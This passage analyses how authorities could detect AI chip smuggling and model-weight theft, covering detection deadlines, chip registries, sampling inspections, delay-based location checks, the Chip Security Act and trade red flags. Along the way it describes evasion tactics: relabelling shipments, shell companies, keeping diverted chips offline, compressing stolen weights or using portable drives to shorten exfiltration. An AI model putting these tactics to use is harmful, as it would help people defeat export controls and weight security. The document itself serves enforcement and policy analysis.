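That conclusion holds if the concern is a fixed capability, such as a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon. US controls on China instead target the most capable models of the day, and the computing used to train those models grows four- to fivefold a year, according to a 2024 estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. If leading models took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and growth continued at that rate, matching the 2026 models with 2024 methods would take 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 460 to 720 days of work for 10,000 chips. The same cluster can therefore become more dangerous in absolute terms while it falls behind the leaders, so an official has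 to say which concern the deadline addresses.

Diverted chips can also run a model that somebody else has trained. Anyone can download the weights of many capable models, and using one requires time only for delivery and setup, not training. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by being run, controls have to cover running models as well as training them.

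Post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further, falls between those two cases. Scher and colleagues would ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to post-train older models, since nobody can recall weights that are already public. At 40 percent utilization, 750 chips reach that total in about four days and 16 chips in about six months.

### Working back to a quantity

The formula for training time can be turned around to find the number of chips to watch for:

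*significant quantity = training FLOP ÷ (time available × peak speed × utilization)*

Suppose the training run that authorities want to prevent takes 10^25 FLOP, the chips are already installed, and the authorities need 180 days to discover a diversion and stop it. The significant quantity is then about 1,600 H100-equivalents, the smallest cluster that could finish the run within those 180 days.

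If discovery and response take 365 days instead of 180, the quantity falls to about 790 chips, so slower authorities have to detect smaller diversions than faster ones do. An agency that adopts a threshold without stating how quickly it can discover and respond to a diversion leaves out a number that the threshold depends on. The 790 figure is close to the US limit of about 750, though this doesn't mean that BIS calculated its limit this way.

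If the chips still need 90 days of shipping and installation, only 90 of the 180 days remain for training, and the quantity rises to about 3,200. Training methods that are three times as efficient would reduce it to about 1,100.

A quantity calculated from the harm it could cause may be too small to detect. The 1,600 chips in this example are far fewer than the 10,000 that satellites can reliably find. An official could raise the threshold to what inspectors can detect, but a diverter could then stay just below it and still finish the run. Cochran has the same worry about plutonium. It is better to keep the calculated quantity and admit that detection is weak at that size.

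### Model weights

The significant quantity for model weights is one complete copy. Once that copy reaches suitable hardware, the conversion time is close to zero, because the thief can load the model and use it without a training run.

A cluster of sixteen H100s would be small enough to escape monitoring under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, but it could run a stolen one-terabyte model for a few users. The chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the model's 1,000 gigabytes with some room for the work in progress. Serving millions of users would take many more chips, and a thief who lacked them would have to wait for them to be shipped and installed.

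The deadline for stopping the theft depends on how long the copying takes:

*transfer time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second*

One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits. Transferring it takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, or 800,000 seconds (about 9.3 days) at 10 megabits per second.

Suppose an alarm goes off one hour after the copying starts, and the security team needs two more hours to check it and cut the connection. By then, a thief on the fast connection has had the whole file for about 47 minutes, while a thief on the slow one has 1.4 percent of it, which is not a working model. If the team needed a full day from the start of the copying to cut the connection, the connection would have to be slower than about 93 megabits per second to keep the thief from getting the whole file.

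A company can thus gain time by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold its weights. A thief can shorten the transfer by storing each weight in fewer bits. If that shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, the 9.3 days become 2.3. A thief who carries the file out on a portable drive avoids the network.

An owner who discovers that model weights have been copied can still fix the security gap and warn others, but nobody can be sure of retrieving a file that the thief may have duplicated. A warning meant to prevent the loss has to come before or during the transfer. But the authorities can sometimes act for months after chips disappear.

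### Four possible standards

Setting a deadline requires a definition of "soon enough" as well as a quantity and a conversion time. Nuclear policy has two possible definitions, timely detection and timely warning, and the Reagan administration's broad approach suggests a third. Wasil and colleagues offer a fourth, written for AI. The table shows how all four apply to 10,000 smuggled chips, which would take 119 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. The example assumes that a response takes 60 days and that a "meaningful advantage" begins at 10^24 FLOP.

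| Standard | Condition | Latest acceptable discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within the conversion time | detection delay ≤ conversion time | day 119 |
| Warning with a stated response time | detection delay + response time ≤ conversion time | day 59 |
| Detection before a meaningful advantage | detection delay < time until the advantage begins | before day 93 |
| Judgment on all factors | officials find the warning adequate | no fixed day |

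Detection within the conversion time is the easiest standard to apply because it needs only technical estimates. Two analysts who agree on the chips and the training run will get the same deadline. But discovery on day 118 of a 119-day conversion would count as a success, even though nobody could do anything in the remaining day.

A standard with a stated response time fixes this and makes officials say what they intend to do. Withholding the next delivery may take days, while getting chips out of a foreign data center may take months or prove impossible. A credible figure is hard to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after detection. Officials who want to meet the standard could assume a quick response, so they should name the measure they would take and base its duration on past cases.

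The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains some of the time limits that such a standard needs. Inspectors might have to be able to get from an international airport to any declared cluster within 12 hours. Governments would announce chip transfers at least 14 days ahead and update their cluster registers at least every 90 days. The register alone would be too slow for 10,000 installed chips, which could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP between two updates.

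Sometimes the response takes longer than the conversion. If a barred customer rents 10,000 installed chips and the authorities need 60 days to respond, they would have to learn of the plan 31 days before the rental begins. Detection after the rental begins can't meet that deadline, but the deadline is still useful because it shows that officials need to check customers in advance or look for signs of preparation.

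Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is "early and reliable", meaning that others are very likely to detect a violation before a country gains any meaningful unauthorized advantage in AI development. The strengths of this standard are that it covers gains made before a training run is finished and includes the probability of detection. Its drawback is that "meaningful" has no agreed definition. In the example, the advantage begins on day 93 if a meaningful advantage is a run of 10^24 FLOP, but on day 90 if it is running existing models on the new chips. Governments would have to agree on the definition before a case arises, because afterwards each would prefer the one that suited it.

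A judgment based on all factors can include evidence that no formula covers, such as a buyer's record or a government's plans. This is attractive for weights, where a two-hour deadline leaves little to calculate and signs that someone is preparing an attack matter most. However, no observation could show that the officials were wrong to call the warning adequate, and they can easily count the same reassuring fact twice, as in the dispute over reprocessing in Japan.

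For chips, the best starting point is a stated response time, combined with a numerical target for the reliability that Wasil and colleagues ask for. A complete standard might require the authorities to have an 80 percent chance of discovering that barred users have 1,600 installed H100-equivalents within 120 days of their gaining them. The authorities would then have 60 days to cut off access before the cluster has performed 10^25 FLOP. For weights, the standard could require a laboratory to have a 95 percent chance of detecting and stopping a network transfer before the first complete copy leaves its systems. Both percentages are policy choices that a government or laboratory might reasonably set higher.

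## Counting chips and checking where they are

An authority that wants to learn of 1,600 diverted H100-equivalents within 120 days has to know how many chips exist and who holds them. The balance that an inspector draws up for one site also works, on paper, for the whole world:

*chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips located or attributed to an owner − chips retired*

### A balance for the whole world

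Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates how many chips the largest designers have sold, based on revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and then assigns the chips to owners. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figures for their balance:

| Line of the balance | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
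| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world total, which implies the same total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips differs because one of Google's newest chips counts as 2.3 H100s.

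Knowing who owns a chip doesn't mean knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house about 3 million H100-equivalents, only 15 percent of the total. Its *AI Chip Owners* also tracks ownership rather than use, so a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's.

The balance leaves out retired chips. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, and most of the world's stock is younger than that, so the omission matters little for now. It will matter more as the stock ages, because a smuggler can claim to have scrapped a missing chip.

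The figures also need updating. On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI corrected its failure to properly subtract Oracle's chips, which had inflated the "other" group by about 1 million H100-equivalents. It is unclear whether the 3.36 million predates that correction, but if it does, the right figure is about 2.4 million. The stock has also grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock has grown at the same rate since the end of 2025, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, and an "other" group of 17 percent would hold almost 7 million.

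### Unknown owners and diverted chips

Most chips in the "other" group probably belong to lawful owners that Epoch AI has not counted separately. According to Epoch AI, these include small cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that run their own models. The largest of the small cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data centers. At the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, CoreWeave alone would have about 850,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the group. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

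Some of the chips have been diverted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If all of them were in the "other" group, they would make up about a fifth of it (9 to 48 percent across the interval). Epoch based this estimate on indictments, press investigations and the number of dealers in China, rather than on a gap in the world total.

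### The smallest loss a balance can reveal

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that most of its 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two. The interval for Google's own chips is narrower, from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, with an estimate of almost 4 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 430,000, or 270 times the 1,600 that the authority wants to notice.

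The test for plutonium plants shows how such errors limit detection. With a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and a 90 percent chance of detection, the smallest loss that inspectors can detect is about 3.6 standard deviations of the balance. If the estimates of chips produced and chips attributed each have a standard deviation of 5 percent, and their errors are independent, the balance has a standard deviation of 1.3 million H100-equivalents and the smallest detectable loss is 4.7 million. With standard deviations of 1 percent, the smallest detectable loss is still about 950,000. Detecting a loss of 1,600 would require the balance to have a standard deviation of about 440, or 0.002 percent of the world total. The real errors partly cancel because Epoch assigns companies shares of the same total, but they would have to cancel almost perfectly for a loss of 1,600 to be detectable.

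Installation delays add to the problem. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months more. At the growth rate above, manufacturers were delivering about 1.5 million H100-equivalents a month at the end of 2025, so a one-month delay would leave about that much capacity sold but not yet installed, even if no chips were diverted.

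A world balance is useful for setting an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, as Koopmanschap and Barten do. Noticing a diversion of 1,600 chips requires counting individual machines, one company at a time. For example, Epoch cites press reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia cataloged machines equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Calculating the difference of about 50,000 chips doesn't require an estimate of world production. The difference doesn't prove smuggling, since the missing chips could be in storage or at another site, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

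### Registries and inventory reports

Counting chips requires a list to check them against. A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, model, owner and declared site, and the date someone last confirmed the entry. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, which is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips. A registry could start more cheaply at the packaging stage, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI chips need.

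If a smuggler sells a chip without reporting the sale, the chip's registry entry stays the same. The entry is still useful because it is now a specific false statement that an inspector can check. If the same serial number turns up at two sites, at least one of the operators needs to explain the duplicate.

Nuclear accounting is a model for keeping the list current. Countries under IAEA safeguards report changes in their stock, list what they find at each physical count, and draw up a balance for the period between counts. A chip operator could similarly report every arrival, sale and retirement, submit a list of serial numbers twice a year, and explain any difference. The nuclear deadlines would be slow for chips, because countries have until 30 days after the end of the month to report a change. A transfer on the first of the month can therefore go unreported for about 60 days, half of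 the 120 days that the authority has.

Power use provides a rough cross-check. A host government that knew a site's declared chip count and electricity use could ask why a data center with 10,000 declared H100-equivalents draws 5 megawatts instead of 10. Chips might be idle or missing. This method would miss the removal of a few hundred chips, because normal changes in workload can shift power use by as much.

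### End-use checks and sampling

In an end-use check, an inspector compares the serial numbers of the machines on site with the export papers. BIS can do this itself. The exporting company or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could also do it, according to Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. No system for accrediting auditors exists yet.

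Inspectors rarely have time to check every server. If a site declares *N* servers, *M* of them are missing and the inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

*chance = 1 − (N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)*

Each fraction is the chance that the next server is present, given that all the earlier ones were present. At eight chips per server, 1,600 H100s fill 200 servers.

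| Servers declared | Servers missing | Servers to check for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 108 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 114 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 1,144 |

The number of servers that inspectors need to check depends mainly on the share that is missing. If an operator has removed a fifth of the servers in a hall, inspectors can easily detect it in a morning. If 200 servers are missing from a company that has 100,000, inspectors need a sample ten times as large as they would for 200 missing from a company that has 10,000, and they have to draw it from all of the larger company's sites.

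Inspection frequency is a tighter limit. If inspectors visit once a year and have a 90 percent chance of noticing the loss on each visit, they have only a 30 percent chance of discovering it within 120 days. Visits every 135 days would raise that to 80 percent, as long as the diverter doesn't know the schedule. If the dates are completely unpredictable, inspectors have to come about every 67 days on average to reach 80 percent.

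For 500 foreign sites, that is about 2,700 visits a year. If each team inspects one site a week for 45 weeks a year, the authority would need 60 teams. BIS also has to check many other kinds of goods. The administration requested $450 million for the whole bureau for fiscal year 2027, according to Avellar, who thinks that even this would not close its resource gap. She recommends on-site inspections only for high-risk exports.

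Inspecting by remote video is cheaper than visiting in person. An auditor tells an employee which aisle to walk down and which serial number to hold up to the camera. Avellar warns that operators can stage or manipulate the picture, including with AI-generated video, though they can also deceive inspectors in person by filling racks with dummy servers. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a stricter view in an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). He and two colleagues judged five groups of methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software all failed on security, and only physical inspections and one form of electronic location check passed.

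The two views are compatible if an auditor uses video calls only to decide where to send an inspector. A call that goes badly is a good reason for a visit, but the auditor should not clear a suspicious buyer just because a call goes well.

### Location checks by signal delay

The electronic method that passed CSET's test measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A technical proposal without named authors, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains how to build such a system. In simplified form, it works like this:

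1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key and a signed certificate. The chip can use the key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature against the certificate.
2. An operator rents servers at known places, called landmarks. They measure the delays between one another to learn how delay relates to distance on the local network.
3. A landmark sends the chip a message and starts a clock. The chip signs a reply and returns it.
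4. The landmark checks the signature, stops the clock and repeats the measurement, typically 20 times. It keeps the shortest time, which is the one least affected by traffic.
5. Several landmarks convert their times into maximum distances. The chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.
6. The operator repeats the test over hours or days and flags the chip only if the readings stay suspicious.

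The physical limit behind the fifth step is simple. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to go there and back:

*maximum distance in kilometers = round trip in milliseconds × 100*

An owner might declare that a chip is in Singapore. If a landmark there gets a reply from the chip after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometers and cannot be in China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A reply after 40 milliseconds places the chip within 4,000 kilometers, an area that includes both Singapore and Shenzhen, so a slow reply proves little by itself.

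This asymmetry makes the method hard to fool. A smuggler can delay a signal by routing it through another country, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fiber, so a radio link from Shenzhen might cut the round trip to about 17 milliseconds, still far more than 2 milliseconds. Stealing the key is a better attack, because a thief could install it in an ordinary computer in Singapore. Most AI chips also need the server's main processor to relay their messages, so the system is secure only if that processor can pass on signatures but not make them.

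In published tests in Europe, researchers used 80 landmarks to locate at least half of the network nodes to within 100 kilometers, and a US test with 450 landmarks achieved similar precision. These results may not apply in Southeast Asia, where networks may send domestic traffic through a neighboring country. An error of several hundred kilometers would still be small enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in China, but sites near a restricted country would need more landmarks or a secure satellite signal.

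IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than location verification. They still recommend inspections as a supplement. BIS can use delay measurements to choose which sites to visit, and inspectors can then see what is there.

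### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Customers use Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, to monitor their own chips across data centers, so a smuggler has no reason to use it. Nvidia confirmed the location feature but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

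The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of check compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it covers the high-performance chips and computers under entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the US control list, and would oblige exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it. His account fits the low cost estimates, but he has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

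Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wrote on November 18 that Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense bill, with a final text expected in December. She says she has no legal experience, but she quotes the committee's text, and two of its features limit what the law would achieve.

Under the act, the Commerce Department would choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits". Company attestations would be another option, according to Newsroom America. The act could therefore pass without requiring any chip to respond to a landmark. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because operators can prepare for inspections they expect.

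The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the law is enacted in December 2026, exporters may not have to comply until December 2027. The requirement would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover chips already abroad that stay with their owners. Foster plans a bill that would go further, under which advanced chips would need a license to operate.

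### Privacy, security and silent chips

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The first objection is stronger against continuous tracking than against a few short messages a week. The second is correct and applies to every method in this section, since none of them shows who is renting a chip, but it is no reason to ignore a chip that is in the wrong country.

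Data center operators also worry about privacy. The campaign group CAIS Action Fund replies that delay-based checks do not enable government surveillance. A measurement accurate to 100 kilometers reveals little about a customer and nothing about the work a chip is doing. Combined with a registry, however, it shows how many chips each company has in each region, which a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would like to know. Congress could reduce the risk by leaving the records with the chip maker and giving BIS only the suspicious cases.

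Using landmarks also creates a security risk. Firewalls normally block the messages that landmarks send, so operators would have to let these messages through, and attackers might look for flaws in the new software. Operators can reduce the risk by allowing connections only to listed landmarks. Inspectors would have to visit the military and research clusters that have no internet connection.

A chip in a crate cannot respond to a delay-based location check, and Avellar notes that these checks give limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. Authorities can cover part of the journey with physical trackers. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that US officials have secretly placed trackers in shipments they considered high-risk. A registry could also set a deadline for each chip's first reply, say 45 days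 after shipment. A smuggler who needs 90 days to transport and install the chips would miss the deadline halfway through. An honest buyer whose construction was delayed would miss it too, and the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would all have missed it.

The easiest way to defeat the system is to keep diverted chips offline, so the only sign of diversion is that they fail to respond. The strength of that sign depends on how often legitimate chips also fail to respond. Suppose that smugglers have 1,600 of the one million chips in a registry and never connect them. If 2 percent of the legitimate chips fail to respond in a given month because of repairs, moves or network faults, that is about 20,000 chips, and only 7 percent of all the unresponsive chips have been diverted. If the rate is 0.1 percent, the diverted share rises to 62 percent. Investigators can improve their odds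 of finding diverted chips by looking for groups, since 200 servers from one shipment that stop responding in the same week are more suspicious than 200 scattered failures.

Chip makers could also design chips to slow down or stop when they miss a check, so that a smuggler who avoids checks loses computing power. *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends allowing this only after thorough testing. With a 2 percent failure rate, a chip maker would slow down about 12 legitimate chips for every diverted one.

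## Trade, price and company records as signs of diversion

Orders, invoices and the buyer's company records can provide the earliest evidence of diversion because they exist before the chip leaves the factory, whereas a location check can begin only once the chip is switched on. Most suspicious signs in these records have innocent explanations, because honest companies also set up subsidiaries, enter new businesses and send goods through third countries.

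BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives sellers eleven red flags for AI chip orders. They include an unknown delivery address and a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power. The table below also covers signs that a government or researcher is more likely than a seller to see.

| Sign | Who holds the record | When it appears | Innocent cause |
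|---|---|---|---|
| Billing country differs from country of use | Chip maker | Up to about four months after the sale | Central invoicing |
| One country's exports don't match another's imports | Customs agencies | One to three months after shipment | Transit, freight costs, different product codes |
| New buyer or unrelated business | Company registries, seller | Before the sale | Start-ups and changes of business during a boom |
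| Payment by a third party | Bank, seller | At payment | One company pays for a whole group |
| Parent company in China | Registries, stock exchange filings | Before the sale | Lawful foreign investment |
| Order exceeds power supply | Data center, electricity company | Before shipment | Site under construction, or several sites |
| Restricted chips on sale in China | Online marketplaces, dealers | Weeks after diversion | Fakes, or chips imported lawfully |
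| Chinese tenders and job advertisements | Buyers and employers in China | Before or after purchase | Old stock, or chips rented abroad |
| No repair requests | Server maker | Months after installation | Own repair staff, or chips in storage |

### Invoices and customs records

The best-known mismatch is between Nvidia's revenue from Singapore and the number of its chips used there. Chen, in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, puts that revenue at $10.2 billion in the quarter ending July 2025, 22 percent of Nvidia's total. Only about 1 percent of the chips are in use in the country, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

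The mismatch between where Nvidia bills and where it ships has a lawful explanation. Global companies commonly centralize billing in a hub and have the goods delivered elsewhere, a Singaporean minister said in February 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *DeepSeek GPU smuggling probe shows Nvidia's Singapore GPU sales are 28% of*). Nvidia's accounts describe the same practice. Central invoicing would produce the mismatch with or without smuggling, so the mismatch is almost no evidence of whether diversion is happening. It is also far too coarse to reveal the diversion of 1,600 chips, which at $30,000 each would cost $48 million, less than 0.5 percent of that quarter's Singapore billings.

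Grunewald and Fist (2025) say that exports to Singapore made up 18 percent of Nvidia's 2024 revenue. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), they argue that Southeast Asia, with only 300 AI companies founded since 2013, was unlikely to need so many chips. But the 18 percent refers to invoices, and physical shipments to Singapore were less than 2 percent of revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*. The growth in billings, from $6.8 billion to $23.7 billion in a year, is a better clue because it followed the tightening of US controls in October 2023. However, demand for AI chips was rising steeply everywhere at the time.

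Nvidia has since stopped publishing the Singapore figure and now sorts revenue by where the customer is headquartered. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that the change revealed another $7.9 billion of 2024 sales to companies headquartered in China. On December 2, 2026, two US senators asked Nvidia where it had shipped the chips billed to Singapore. A list of delivery addresses would be far more useful than either way of sorting revenue.

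Customs agencies do record where goods go, and an analyst can compare two countries' records:

*trade gap = A's recorded exports to B − B's recorded imports from A*

Suppose country A records $900 million of server exports to country B, and B records $700 million of server imports from A. Some of the servers may still be at sea, and B may have left out goods passing through to other countries or filed some servers under another product code. If no difference in timing or recording explains the $200 million gap, some servers probably never reached B.

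The comparison misses chips that enter B lawfully and leave under a false label. Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist. In such cases the two countries' figures agree, so an investigator has to compare B's imports with the chips in B's data centers.

Trade figures were more useful for detecting diversion to Russia. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan imported far more from US chip companies, with no obvious new use for the goods. Diversion through Malaysia is harder to detect this way because the country has attracted almost $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, which could explain a rise in chip imports.

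Records of individual shipments are more useful because they name companies. The New York Times used them to show that Aivres, a Californian server maker, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The newspaper published its analysis in late 2026, more than two years after the earliest of these shipments, although the records had existed long before then.

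Since July 2025 Malaysia has required 30 days' notice before anyone exports US AI chips or moves them through the country, according to Evertiq's *Malaysia imposes trade permits for AI chips of US origin* (2025). A smuggler who declares chips as tea won't give notice, but if inspectors open the crate, the failure to give notice is a clear offense they can pursue.

### The buyer's age, business and owners

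BIS advises sellers to check whether a customer was founded after October 2022, when the controls began. Smugglers often need new companies, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that setting up a shell company online takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under US investigation, emerged in 2023 and soon committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips. But ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and set off an investment boom, so many honest AI companies are just as young.

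An unrelated line of business is just as ambiguous a sign of diversion. CBS News found that Agencia Comercial Spirits, a company in Taiwan known mainly for selling whisky, had agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for $120 million, almost 200 times its 2025 net income of $609,000. The company said it was looking for opportunities outside its core business. A seller should ask who is paying and who will use the servers, but a small company might make the same deal simply because it hopes to profit from the AI boom.

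Payment from an unexpected place can also be a sign of diversion. G4Media's *Cum a ocolit China reglementările americane pentru a avea acces la cipurile* describes a US company that allegedly shipped chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia and received payment mainly through Hong Kong. A bank sees such a payment on the day it arrives but may not know what the goods are. BIS has separate guidance for banks and for freight forwarders, who see other parts of the same sale. Multinational groups often pay all their bills through one company, so the payer's identity matters more than the country the payment comes from.

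The whisky company's servers came from RiCloud AI, a data center company in San Jose, California. RiCloud had become an Nvidia partner by December 2025, ten weeks after it was incorporated, and it later gained preferred status, with priority access to advanced chips. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as American, but RiCloud's parent, Yuxing InfoTech, has its headquarters in Shenzhen. Aivres, a Californian company, also has a Chinese parent, Inspur. Aivres dropped the Inspur name after the United States blacklisted Inspur companies in March 2023.

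The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing, and Aivres is not on the blacklist. A sale inside the United States is not an export, and Chinese ownership alone doesn't show that anyone intends to divert chips. Ownership matters more when the chips go abroad, because a Chinese parent then triggers the license requirement. Yuxing is publicly traded in Hong Kong, so a seller could have checked who owned RiCloud before the first delivery.

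### Power supply and repairs

An order for more chips than the buyer's site can power is one of the stronger warning signs of diversion, and it appears before shipment. Running 1,000 H100s takes about 1 megawatt, so a buyer who orders 2,400 for a hall with a 1-megawatt supply can run fewer than half of them. US prosecutors allege that the buyer in the largest smuggling case to date could not store or use all the servers it ordered, according to Epoch AI.

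BIS recommends that sellers obtain written confirmation of a data center's power, cooling and space, and visit the site or send an auditor. An honest buyer's site may lack enough capacity because it is still being built or because the buyer plans to divide the chips among several sites. The seller can test that explanation by asking for the electricity contract and the completion date.

Adequate power doesn't prove that a buyer is legitimate, though. Grunewald and Fist recount a case in which a Malaysian broker rented data center space for 2,400 H100s to fool any Nvidia inspectors. The chips left for China some weeks later. They think low power use, few customers or a lack of repair requests would later expose a cloud company acting as a front.

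Repair requests can serve as a rough test for diversion. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates that about 5 percent of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year in heavy use. At that rate, about 26 of 1,600 chips would fail in 120 days. If the server maker receives no repair requests in that time, the chips may be idle or somewhere else, or the buyer may be replacing failed chips from its own spares. The paper extrapolates the 5 percent figure from Nvidia's specifications and an older supercomputer, so only a complete absence of requests would be useful evidence.

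### Markets, tenders and job advertisements in China

Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise them. Deccan Herald's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, a reprint of a 2024 New York Times investigation, describes a Shenzhen vendor who offered delivery in two weeks. Another dealer had shipped servers with more than 2,000 chips in a $103 million deal, or about $50,000 per chip.

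Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for H100s and H200s on three Chinese websites. Nvidia launched both chips after the export controls began, so the listings could not be for stock imported lawfully before then. That reasoning no longer holds for the H200, because the United States has licensed it for some Chinese buyers since January 2026.

The listings represent about 100,000 chips in total if each of the 57 server listings represents 1,200 chips and each of the 75 single-card listings represents 400. Only some sellers stated their stock, and the authors call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several dealers may have advertised the same chips, and some may have had none.

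Prices are hard to interpret. Smuggled chips cost little more than lawful ones in the United States, according to Grunewald and Fist, while Epoch AI puts the resale price at up to twice what the server maker charges. A low price can mean that smuggling is easy or that demand is weak. In July 2025 the United States again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, and this seems to have reduced demand for smuggled chips. Rental prices are ambiguous for the same reason. Officials can use prices to judge whether smuggling as a whole is becoming harder, but not to identify a shipment to stop.

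Tenders can identify buyers. C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates smuggling through public records, reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. It published the result in August 2024, almost two years after the controls began. A tender also doesn't prove a purchase, because it may attract no bids. A job advertisement for an engineer to run restricted chips is weaker evidence, because the employer may be renting them abroad. A Chinese workshop that repairs H100s shows that some are in the country, but not how they got there.

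### Why most flagged buyers are innocent

The first two official red flags cover a customer who bought no advanced chips before October 2022 and one who did but has bought significantly more since. Because the market has grown so fast, almost every large buyer fits one of these descriptions. The flags for an unsuitable address or missing power supply are more useful for judging an individual buyer.

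As with unresponsive chips, most buyers that a red flag picks out can be innocent. Suppose 2,000 companies order AI servers for the first time in a given year, and 40 of them plan to divert the chips. Suppose also that 90 percent of the diverters were founded after October 2022, compared with 40 percent of the honest buyers. Treating a founding date after October 2022 as a red flag would pick out 36 diverters and 784 honest companies, so only about 4 percent of the flagged buyers would be diverters.

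Asking each of the 820 companies for its electricity contract takes little effort, while refusing to sell to all of them would be unreasonable. Suppose half of the diverters have ordered more chips than they can power, compared with 2 percent of the honest buyers. If over-ordering is unrelated to a company's age, 18 diverters and about 16 honest companies show both signs. Diverters then make up 53 percent of the companies with both signs, which easily justifies visiting them. But the two-sign test misses the other 22 diverters.

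In practice, the two signs are probably related, since new companies are more likely to have unfinished buildings. If 6 percent of the new honest companies lack sufficient power, 47 of them show both signs, and the share of diverters among all companies showing both signs falls to 28 percent.

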